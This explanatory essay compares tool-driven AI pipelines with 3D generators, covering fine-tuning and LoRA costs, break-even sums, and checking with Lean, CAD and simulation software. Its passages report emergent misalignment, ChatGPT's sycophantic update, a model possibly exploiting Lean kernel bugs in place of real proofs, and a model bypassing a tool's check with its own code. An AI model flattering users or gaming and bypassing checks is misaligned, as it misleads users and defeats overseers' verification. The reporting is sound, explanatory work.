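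The remaining protection is human approval. If a run has 40 tool calls and each takes 20 seconds to read, approving every call adds more than 13 minutes. The shared planning study suggests that people would also check less carefully toward the end. It makes more sense to let the model change the scene freely between checkpoints and require approval only before it deletes files, spends money or sends anything to another system. The approval request should show the exact files, amount or recipient, because a person who sees only the model's summary may approve the wrong thing.

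## What it costs to change how the system behaves

Lowering the shade repairs only one lamp. A studio that keeps getting floating shades, or wants thicker stems on all its lamps, has to change what the system does on every later job. Supporters of the tool-driven pipeline say this doesn't require retraining a network, which was also the argument for MRKL's modules in 2022. Users of a single generator also have several options short of full retraining.

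### From one number to a new model

Suppose the studio wants thicker stems. It could make any of these changes, which run roughly from cheapest to most expensive within each system:

| System | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | Parameter | Increase one stem's radius from 0.01 m to 0.015 m |
| Pipeline | Script | Calculate the stem's radius from the lamp's height |
| Pipeline | Instructions | Tell the driving model at the start of every job to use thick stems |
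| Pipeline | Documentation | Add an approved lamp script that the model can look up |
| Pipeline | Tool | Write a lamp-building function that rejects thin stems |
| Pipeline | Driving model | Switch to another model, or fine-tune the current one |
| Generator | Prompt | Ask for a thick stem |
| Generator | Reference image | Supply a picture of a lamp with a thick stem |
| Generator | Adapter | Train a small add-on with examples of the studio's lamps |
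| Generator | Fine-tuning | Train the whole network further on those examples |
| Generator | Full retraining | Train a new network from the beginning |

The changes that are easiest to make are also the weakest. A new radius affects only the lamps that one script makes. An instruction covers every job, but the driving model may not follow it, just as a generator may not follow part of a prompt. A function that rejects thin stems works with any driving model, although a model that can run its own Python code could bypass it.

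Both lists end with a trained network. If the driving model can't design a convincing bird, better documentation may not help, and the studio may need a different model. The pipeline avoids retraining only when people can edit the cause of a problem.

### How adapters work

Fine-tuning a whole generator adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, and requires storing a full copy of the network for each version. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, trains fewer numbers and needs less storage per version. It adds small trainable matrices to the network's layers and leaves the original weights fixed (*UnGuide*, 2025).

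A layer typically multiplies its input *x* by a large matrix of weights *W*. LoRA adds a second term:

output = *Wx* + *BAx*.

The matrix *A* reduces the input to a short list of *r* numbers, and *B* expands that list back to full length. *B* usually starts as all zeros, so the network behaves as before until training adjusts *A* and *B*.

The networks in TRELLIS.2 have a width of 1,536, according to Xiang and colleagues. A square matrix of that width contains 1,536 × 1,536 = 2,359,296 weights. With *r* = 16, *A* and *B* together contain 2 × 1,536 × 16 = 49,152 weights, about 2% as many. The small *r* also limits what the adapter can learn, because the adapter can respond to only 16 patterns in the layer's input. That may be enough for a new visual style but too few for an ability the generator lacks.

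A studio can keep one generator, plus a small adapter file for each style. Removing the file restores the original network exactly. Developers can also train an adapter to stop an image generator from drawing a particular thing, as in *UnGuide*.

LoRA doesn't always save much time. *Tadpole* (2026) reports that fine-tuning the whole of a medium-sized physics model took 40 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for an hour), while LoRA took 36 on the same type of processor. Its larger savings are usually in memory and storage, which can let people train on a cheaper machine.

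Leaving the original weights fixed can also help a network keep its old skills, as *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) notes. *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (2026) measured this in the network behind CLIP scores. After full fine-tuning on satellite images, the network classified 97.2% of them correctly but kept only 41.2% of its earlier accuracy on pictures of everyday things. With LoRA, the figures were 95.2% and 86.4%. LoRA did worse at learning one of the other tasks, so an adapter isn't always a good substitute for full fine-tuning.

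### What training costs

*Z-Image* (2025) gives an unusually detailed breakdown of what it cost to train an image generator from Alibaba. Training took 314,000 GPU-hours, or about $628,000 at $2 an hour. About $295,000 of this was for training on small pictures, and $285,000 was for training on larger pictures and editing. The last stage, which included fine-tuning and training on human preferences, cost $48,000.

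The difference in cost between early and late training can be even larger for language models. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports that training a complete model took 250,000 GPU-hours and cost about €500,000. Only 4,000 of those hours, costing about €8,000, went to final fine-tuning and alignment. *Puro-2B* (2026) describes a small language model that cost much less to train, under $5,090.

The cost of correcting a model depends on when in training the fault arose. If Z-Image's developers could fix a problem by repeating the last stage, they would pay less than 8% of the full training cost. If the problem came from the first pictures the network learned from, they might have to pay for nearly all of the training again. The developers can search the training data for the pictures that caused a particular failure and remove them, but a network that has already learned from those pictures still needs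 more training.

3D generators can be cheaper to train. *Generative 3D Gaussians with Learned Density Control* reports about 21 days of training on 32 GPUs, or roughly 16,000 GPU-hours, which would cost about $32,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. *UniLat3D* (2025) used 64 GPUs for up to two weeks and saved some work by starting with parts of TRELLIS.

These estimates cover processor time but not salaries or data collection. They also depend heavily on the rental price. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) uses $14.21 an hour for Nvidia's newer B200, about seven times the price assumed for Z-Image, although a B200 also does more work in an hour.

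Developers may have to pay for several attempts to change a model's behaviour. *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes current training as guess-and-check, in which developers train a model, test it, adjust the training and try again. Goodfire hopes to let developers choose what a model learns from each example. For instance, a model trained on mathematics solutions written in the style of a pirate could learn the mathematics without the style. This could make corrections cheaper, but Goodfire says its current techniques can shape only relatively simple behaviour.

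### Changes that spread further than intended

Testing adds to the cost of fine-tuning, because training a model for one purpose can change how it does other things. *DriftScope* (2026) examined image generators after people had added or removed a concept. Accuracy on some unrelated concepts fell by as much as 18.9 percentage points, while the overall FID score barely changed. A studio that adapts a generator to draw its lamps should therefore also test how well it draws other things, such as chairs and people.

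The driving model in a pipeline carries the same risk. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which GPT-4o, after researchers fine-tuned it on insecure code, gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found the effect partly predictable. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, it was stronger on prompts that the original model represented as closer to the harmful examples, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness.

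The size of the effect is uncertain. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced it in *An Emergent Mirage* but found that it depended heavily on superficial features of the data. Earlier work had suggested that a little more training could quickly reverse the damage, but most of that apparent recovery disappeared once the team controlled for answer length. All this work used deliberately harmful examples, so training on sound Blender scripts should be less risky.

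Ordinary training can also have odd side effects. OpenAI trained its models to offer a "Nerdy" personality and unknowingly gave high rewards to metaphors about goblins and similar creatures. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that this personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. During training, the mentions increased by nearly the same proportion in responses without the personality.

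OpenAI had already started training GPT-5.5 when it found the cause. It removed the reward and filtered the data for later training. For GPT-5.5 in Codex, it added an instruction to suppress mentions of goblins, and it published a command that lets users remove that instruction. People can read and reverse an instruction like this in minutes, but it doesn't remove the tendency from the model's weights.

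### Going back to an older model

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT sycophantic. It flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had combined several changes that looked beneficial individually, including a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Automatic tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update.

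OpenAI finished releasing the ChatGPT update on a Friday, and by Sunday the problem was clear. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the instructions that ChatGPT receives before a conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. This was much faster than training a replacement. But it also removed the update's other changes, such as more recent data, because changes to a model's weights, unlike edits to a script, are hard to reverse one at a time.

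An older version is less useful if users need something better. Stability AI released the image generator Stable Diffusion 3 Medium in June 2024. The company later admitted in *Introducing Stable Diffusion 3.5* that the model hadn't fully met its standards or its users' expectations. It decided against "a quick fix" and spent about four months developing a new version. For the new Medium model, it changed the network's design and the training. Stability AI doesn't give the cost.

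### Fine-tuning a model or giving it examples

Two studies tried to improve the Blender scripts that language models write. *BlenderLLM* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned a model, while *BlenderRAG* (Rondelli, Pivi and Gabbrielli, 2026) gave models relevant examples without changing them. This BlenderRAG is separate from LL3M's documentation database of the same name.

Du and colleagues started with 135 handwritten requests and used a language model to expand them to about 50,000. GPT-4o wrote a script for each request, Blender rendered the result from four angles, and GPT-4o judged whether it matched the request. People reviewed more than 10,000 results and approved 2,000, which the team used to fine-tune Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. In three further rounds, the model wrote new scripts, automatic filters selected 2,000 of them, and the model trained on those.

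Each round of fine-tuning BlenderLLM took about 21 minutes on four GPUs, or 1.4 GPU-hours. The four rounds took 5.6 GPU-hours in total, which would cost about $11 at $2 per GPU-hour. Rondelli and colleagues write that approaches like BlenderLLM need hundreds of GPU-hours. Their estimate may be right if it includes data preparation and failed experiments, but it is far too high for the reported fine-tuning alone.

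The human reviews were probably much more expensive. Two people checked each result independently, and a third settled disagreements. If each check took two minutes, checking 10,000 results twice would take about 670 hours.

On 200 real requests from online forums, three rounds of fine-tuning cut the share of scripts that failed from 37% to 3.5% and raised the model's average score, as judged by GPT-4o, from 0.310 to 0.664. OpenAI's much larger o1-preview scored 0.583. A fourth round lowered the fine-tuned model's score to 0.608. GPT-4o had also written the original training scripts, so it may have favoured a model that learned from them. Du and colleagues note that they didn't train the model for conversations with several turns, which a user needs when revising an object.

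Rondelli and colleagues collected 500 examples across 50 kinds of object, each with a description, a script and a picture. Claude Opus 4.1 drafted the scripts, and experienced Blender users corrected them. For each new request, the system finds the three most similar examples and adds their descriptions and scripts to the driving model's input. The system itself runs on an ordinary laptop, but users must pay for the driving model.

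The team tested four models on 30 objects that were not in the collection:

| Driving model | Scripts that ran without examples | Scripts that ran with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.3% | 76.7% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 56.6% | 66.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 53.3% | 80.0% |
| Mistral Large | 10.1% | 56.7% |
| Average | 40.8% | 70.0% |

The match between descriptions and renders also improved, from 0.41 to 0.77 on a CLIP-based scale. These results don't show which method is better, because the two studies used different requests, models and scores.

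Fine-tuning costs money up front, but the model then needs no extra text for each request. With retrieval, three scripts could add between 9,000 and 72,000 characters to each request, or very roughly 2,000 to 18,000 tokens. At $2 per million tokens, that would cost between about half a cent and 4 cents per request.

Examples are easier to maintain than a fine-tuned model. All four models in the test used the same collection, and a person can correct an outdated example in a text editor. To move BlenderLLM to a newer base model, a team could reuse the training data but would have to fine-tune and test the new model.

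### What a pipeline costs to keep running

Every run of a pipeline incurs a charge for tokens. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* lists GPT-6 Sol's prices as $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Having the provider temporarily store, or cache, input text costs $2.50 per million tokens, and rereading the cached text costs $0.20 per million.

Suppose making a lamp takes 20 calls to the driving model. The run starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and documentation, and each call adds 1,000 tokens written by the model and 1,000 from Blender. The model processes the whole record again on every call, which adds up to 580,000 input tokens. The run costs about 43 cents with caching and $1.36 without. Real runs can cost more, especially if they include many pictures. In *3DHarnessBench*, Opus 5 cost $7.92 per object.

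Longer instructions also make every run more expensive. Another 10,000 tokens of house rules would add about 6 cents to this run, or $6,300 over 100,000 runs. The studio might save money by moving some of those rules into a tool.

Generators usually cost less per run. *AssetGen* (2026) produces a 3D object with colours and a controlled number of polygons in about 30 seconds. If one processor at $2 an hour is enough, each object costs less than 2 cents.

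Pipelines also need maintenance when the software changes, as the outdated commands in *3DCodeBench* showed. A studio can put off this work by keeping an old version, but it then misses later improvements. Lu and colleagues took this approach when they told LL3M's users to install Blender 4.4.

The language model that operates the software may also be withdrawn. Anthropic announced in October 2025 that it would retire Claude Sonnet 3.7, and withdrew it on 19 February 2026 (*Model deprecations*). LL3M used that model to write its scripts, so Lu and colleagues closed its server. The objects and scripts that people had already made still work.

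Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model and recommends a replacement. Developers can change the model's name in a program in seconds, but they also need to check that their instructions work with the new model. Other settings may have changed too. For example, since October 2026, the newest version of Anthropic's programming interface has rejected requests that set the "temperature", which controls how random a model's answers are.

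Retiring a model also makes research on it harder to repeat. Anthropic withdrew Sonnet 4.5 from its own platform on 30 November 2026, about six months after Rondelli and colleagues published their tests of it.

A studio can avoid this by using an open-weight driving model and keeping a copy, though it may give up some quality. The same is true of generators.

### A break-even example

The total cost of either system is:

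total = set-up + (changes × cost per change) + (runs × cost per run) + (years × yearly upkeep).

The figures below are invented. They are based on the assumptions that the studio fine-tunes an existing generator and that most later changes need a new adapter, including new data and tests.

| Invented cost | Pipeline | Generator |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up | $10,000 | $40,000 |
| Each change | $200 | $5,000 |
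| Each run | $1.00 | $0.05 |
| Upkeep per year | $6,000 | $2,000 |

In the first year, a studio that made 5,000 runs and 20 changes would pay $25,000 for the pipeline or $142,250 for the generator. With 200,000 runs and two changes, it would pay $216,400 for the pipeline or $62,000 for the generator.

If *k* is the number of changes and *n* the number of runs, the first-year costs are equal when

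16,000 + 200*k* + *n* = 42,000 + 5,000*k* + 0.05*n*,

which gives *n* = (26,000 + 4,800*k*) / 0.95. With two changes, the generator becomes cheaper after about 37,500 runs. With 20 changes, it takes about 128,000. Over three years with two changes a year, the generator needs only about 16,400 runs a year to break even, because the set-up cost is spread over a longer period and the pipeline costs more to maintain.

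The break-even point depends heavily on what a change requires. If the studio could make both changes by rewording the prompt, at $200 each, the generator would break even after about 27,400 runs. If the studio needed only one change in the year but had to spend $628,000 on full retraining, the generator would break even after about 688,000 runs.

The calculation also assumes that every result is usable. Suppose a person spends a minute checking each object, at a cost of 50 cents, and accepts 60% of the pipeline's objects and 20% of the generator's. An accepted object then costs $1.50 / 0.6 = $2.50 with the pipeline and $0.55 / 0.2 = $2.75 with the generator. On these numbers, the generator would never make up for its higher set-up cost. The generator would do much better if software could check the objects, or if the studio needed background props and could accept nearly all of them.

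The pipeline's cost per run can also fall almost to zero. If a shop wants the same lamp in 200 heights, the driving model can write one script, and Blender can run it once for each height without using more tokens. The generator's low cost per run matters most when a studio needs many different objects and seldom changes its requirements.

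## When the software can check the answer

In the last break-even calculation, a person's check cost 50 cents per object, ten times as much as running the generator. Software that could judge the objects would remove most of that cost, but Blender mainly carries out commands and doesn't report silent faults.

Some programs also test a result against a requirement. The strictest example is Lean, which checks mathematical proofs. Engineering design and simulation programs do this in part. They can detect overlapping parts or calculate how far a beam will bend, but they cannot check whether the user described the right beam.

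### What Lean checks

Lean is a proof assistant, a program in which people write mathematics so precisely that a computer can check every step. Leonardo de Moura introduced it in 2013 while at Microsoft, according to Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. A Lean theorem has a statement and a proof. This one adds up the heights that determine where the desk lamp's shade belongs, in millimetres:

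```lean
theorem shade_height : 30 + 400 + 75 = 505 := rfl
```

The statement is the equation, and the proof is `rfl`, which makes Lean calculate both sides and confirm that they match. With 545, the height that left the shade floating, Lean would report an error. But this line doesn't require the shade to touch the stem, so whoever wrote it had to choose the right numbers to add.

Longer proofs can build on Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems. A small program called the kernel checks each proof against the rules of logic, no matter how a person or model arrived at it. A model operating the software can therefore guess freely, because a wrong guess fails the check. Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, argues that the contents of a proof are in theory irrelevant once the statement is correct. In practice, a badly organised proof can be hard to update or use too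 much memory.

The statement can still be wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a Lean version that allows any natural numbers. In Lean these include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this version is false, but Lean still accepts it as a properly written statement.

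Nobody could prove that version, so the mistake would be found. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because its proof can pass. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. Xena reports that for around 38 of these, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not said that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code passed could easily have assumed the theorem had been checked.

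Checking a statement can be a large job. A recent Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, an algebra theorem known for its long proof, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who had carefully checked the hardest of them.

The kernel can also contain bugs. AI models found several in 2026, raising the worry that a model might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, had not seen a model do this unless someone asked it to. He still built another checker, con-leche, with a proof that its method can't accept a false theorem if ordinary set theory is consistent. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, says Claude wrote the checker and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. Lean now comes with four extra checkers, so that a bug in one is unlikely to affect them all.

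### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

These precautions soon mattered. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns a function that for *s* greater than 1 equals

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. The hypothesis is that all the other points have real part ½. The positions of these points limit how far the count of prime numbers can differ from a smooth estimate.

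On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he found with Claude. It also covers the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet *L*-functions, a related family. He published 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, without a paper explaining the argument.

The people who maintain Lean and its library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four tests. First, the statement had to be right, and it was already in Mathlib, where experts had examined it. Second, the code had to compile, and dozens of people reported that it did. Third, the code had to prove that exact statement, so the community put the statement in a separate file and used two independent tools to compare it with the code. Fourth, several checkers accepted the proof, using an exported copy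 that could not run any malicious code hidden in the original.

Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out the simple cheat of adding the desired result as an assumption. An independent checker called nanoda also accepted all 1,484,729 definitions and theorems on which the results depend.

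The first attempts to shorten the proof achieved little. A community project tried deleting everything the final theorems didn't use, but this removed at most about 8% of the code, and the shortened version never compiled (Jay, 2026, *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, in the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI).

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a complete rewrite of about 76,000 lines. The original had taken 21 hours to compile on a powerful server, but an ordinary 12-core computer could compile the new version in one to two hours. The theorem statements were unchanged. By the next day, all six kernels in Rubinstein's test had accepted the new proof.

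Rewriting an entire Blender script could change approved parts without anyone noticing. In Lean, a model can safely replace a whole proof as long as the statement stays the same and Lean accepts the new proof. For complete rewrites, a reliable check is therefore more useful than readable code.

### Certainty without understanding

Every step of the original proof is open to inspection, but hardly anyone can follow all of it. At 20 seconds a line, reading its 17 million lines would take about 47 years of full-time work. The 76,000-line version would take about ten and a half weeks. Understanding why a line is there is much harder than reading it, and according to Jay, only one of the original files contained comments. Sernau's team also posted a more readable edition with guides and explanations, which is about four times as long as the compact one.

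Rubinstein has been writing a guide for human readers, with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini. The draft of 22 November is 265 pages long. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from a central inequality, but reduces that inequality to 13 further hypotheses and doesn't prove any of them outright. The Lean proof is complete, so the gaps are only in the explanation.

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into 14 components. It separates one difficult estimate about prime numbers from the better-understood steps that lead from it to the final result. Lean can check those steps separately if the estimate is taken as an assumption. A mathematician can thus study one part and leave the rest to the software, much as an artist can edit a lamp's shade without studying its base.

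Even so, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to distil the proof's ideas. Alpöge himself released the proof before he had mastered much of the mathematics around it.

Mathematicians disagree about how much this matters. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Benjamin Friedman writes about OpenAI's papers. He believes results that pass in Lean but calls this basically an appeal to authority, since he has not convinced himself by studying them. The authority is unusually good, because anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check with programs that different people wrote. But repeating the check doesn't give a person a new idea to use on another problem. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) wants mathematicians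 to give academic credit for explanations of why an argument works, as they have long done for proofs.

A language model operating expert software solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and the software confirmed that the answer was right. The result is impressive but also awkward for the pipeline's supporters, because the complete record of steps did not make the answer easy to understand.

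### Computer-aided design

Engineers use computer-aided design (CAD) programs to describe parts with exact dimensions. These programs can measure a hole or find two parts that overlap. But they can't detect that a bracket's 6 mm hole is too small unless someone specifies that it should fit an 8 mm bolt.

*Generating CAD Code with Vision-Language Models for 3D Designs* (Alrashedy, Tambwekar and colleagues, 2024) introduced CADCodeVerify, an early attempt to automate the missing judgement of whether the object matches the request. A model such as GPT-4 wrote a script for CadQuery, a Python-based CAD language, and corrected it if it returned an error. Once the script ran, the model turned the user's request into two to five yes-or-no questions and answered them from four pictures of the object, with "unclear" as a third option. It then revised the script to address every question it had not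 answered "yes".

Compared with earlier work, the method reduced the distance between GPT-4's objects and the target shapes by 7.3% on 200 objects, and raised the share of scripts that ran by 5.5%. The same model made the object, chose the questions and answered them, so it could miss the same requirement each time. Alrashedy and colleagues scaled every object to fit a cube of the same size before measuring its distance from the target, so a bracket twice the correct size could still score well.

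They also gave the model exact measurements from FreeCAD, an open-source CAD program. FreeCAD compared 13 properties, such as width and volume, with those of the correct object. This feedback was precise, but it required a finished copy of the target, as full access did in *3DHarnessBench*.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LMBuild*, tested much newer models in October 2026, and asked whether their objects would work. Each system received the name of an object, such as "wheelchair", and a reference picture. The language models could take parts from a collection or create their own, place them, and specify joints, materials and an order of assembly. The study covered 200 objects and 30 systems, including 11 specialised ones such as mesh generators. It used 12 measures, each scored from 0 to 100. Five of them show where the problems lie:

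| System | No collisions | Stable | Has the functional parts | Joints and movement | Works in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 95.9 | 86.7 | 45.3 | 41.7 | 19.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.7 | 84.0 | 44.9 | 42.7 | 22.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 97.4 | 87.5 | 44.2 | 42.5 | 20.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 83.4 | 78.5 | 28.8 | 16.7 | 10.5 |
| PhysX-Anything | 88.9 | 49.8 | 8.7 | 5.1 | 1.9 |

The best models have nearly eliminated the errors that simple geometric checks can detect. Their wheelchairs rarely have overlapping parts, but they may lack a brake or have a wheel that turns the wrong way. In the last column, the best score for working in simulation is 22.1, although in the paper's text the best scores are in the mid-30s. Both are far below the scores for stability.

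A system can score perfectly on one measure and poorly on another. BrickGPT, which builds models from toy bricks, scored 100 for avoiding collisions but 13 for appearance. A version of the 3D generator Cube3D scored highest for appearance, at 82.2, ahead of every language model tested.

Liu and colleagues then let the models revise their objects over three rounds. After each round, software returned six pictures and a report of problems such as collisions, loose parts and faulty joints. Overall scores rose by only about 2%, perhaps because the models could already inspect their work during the first round.

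Stating in the request what the object had to do helped much more. It raised the score for having the right parts by 10.3 points and the score for working in simulation by 12. A user who wants a wheelchair with brakes may therefore gain more from mentioning the brakes than from running another round of checks.

### A simulation that finishes on wrong assumptions

Engineers also use simulation programs to predict how a design will behave. In finite element analysis, the program divides an object into many small pieces and solves equations for forces, heat or other quantities across them. *FEABench* (Mudur, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models could solve physics and engineering problems by operating COMSOL Multiphysics, a commercial finite element program. The models read a problem in words and wrote the commands to build and run the simulation. A model set up as an agent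 could also examine the program's replies and revise its work.

The best method produced commands that COMSOL could execute 88% of the time. Today's models would probably do better. However, this figure measures only execution, and a command can run without error and still give the wrong material to a part.

Suppose a desk lamp has a horizontal steel arm 0.5 m long and 10 mm square, with a 2 kg lamp head at the end. The head weighs about 20 N. Ignoring the arm's own weight, its end should drop by

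*d* = *FL*³ / (3*EI*),

where *F* is the load, *L* the length and *E* the stiffness of the material. *I* depends on the cross-section, and for a square bar of width *b* it is *b*⁴ / 12. With *E* at 200 billion pascals for steel, the drop is 5 mm.

If the driving model leaves the arm unattached, the program will normally stop with an error, because the arm is free to fall. But if the driving model specifies steel when the real arm is aluminium, the simulation finishes without an error and gives a drop of 5 mm. Aluminium is about a third as stiff, so the real drop is about 14 mm. If a joint also turned by one degree under the load, the arm would drop nearly 9 mm more, and the simulation would miss this too if the driving model had fixed the joint rigidly.

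Dividing the arm into smaller pieces would make the 5 mm figure more precise without making it right. Engineers use "verification" to mean testing whether a program solves its equations accurately, and "validation" to mean testing whether those equations describe the real object. Validation usually needs evidence from outside the simulation, such as a measurement of how far the real arm drops when 2 kg is hung from it.

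### What a checker changes

The programs differ in how much judgement they leave to a person:

| Software | What it checks | What a person must still judge | How to repair a failed run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blender | Whether commands run | Whether the result looks right and meets the request | Correct the command after an error; look or measure to find silent faults |
| Lean | Whether the proof establishes the statement | Whether the statement is the intended one, and why the proof works | Replace the rejected step; if the statement is wrong, correct it and prove the new one |
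| CAD program | Whether shapes are valid, and dimensions or overlaps on request | Whether the part will do its job | Change the dimension or joint, rebuild the part and check it again |
| Simulation program | Whether it can solve the equations it was given | Whether the materials, loads and supports match reality | Correct the set-up after an error; compare a suspicious result with a measurement |

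None of these checks depends on how a system reached its answer. If one network wrote a whole Lean proof in a single attempt, the kernel would check it the same way. Cheap checking could favour generators. With the invented costs and acceptance rates from the break-even example, free checking would reduce the cost of an accepted object to 25 cents for the generator and $1.67 for the pipeline.

But software can test only what the result contains. Several generators in *LMBuild* produced shapes without joints, so Liu and colleagues used another program, Particulate, to infer where the joints should be. These objects scored between 2.3 and 3.8 for joints and movement, against about 42 for the best language models. Particulate's errors may explain some of those low scores, but a language model that builds a door hinge can specify its axis directly, and the software can then test whether the door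 opens.
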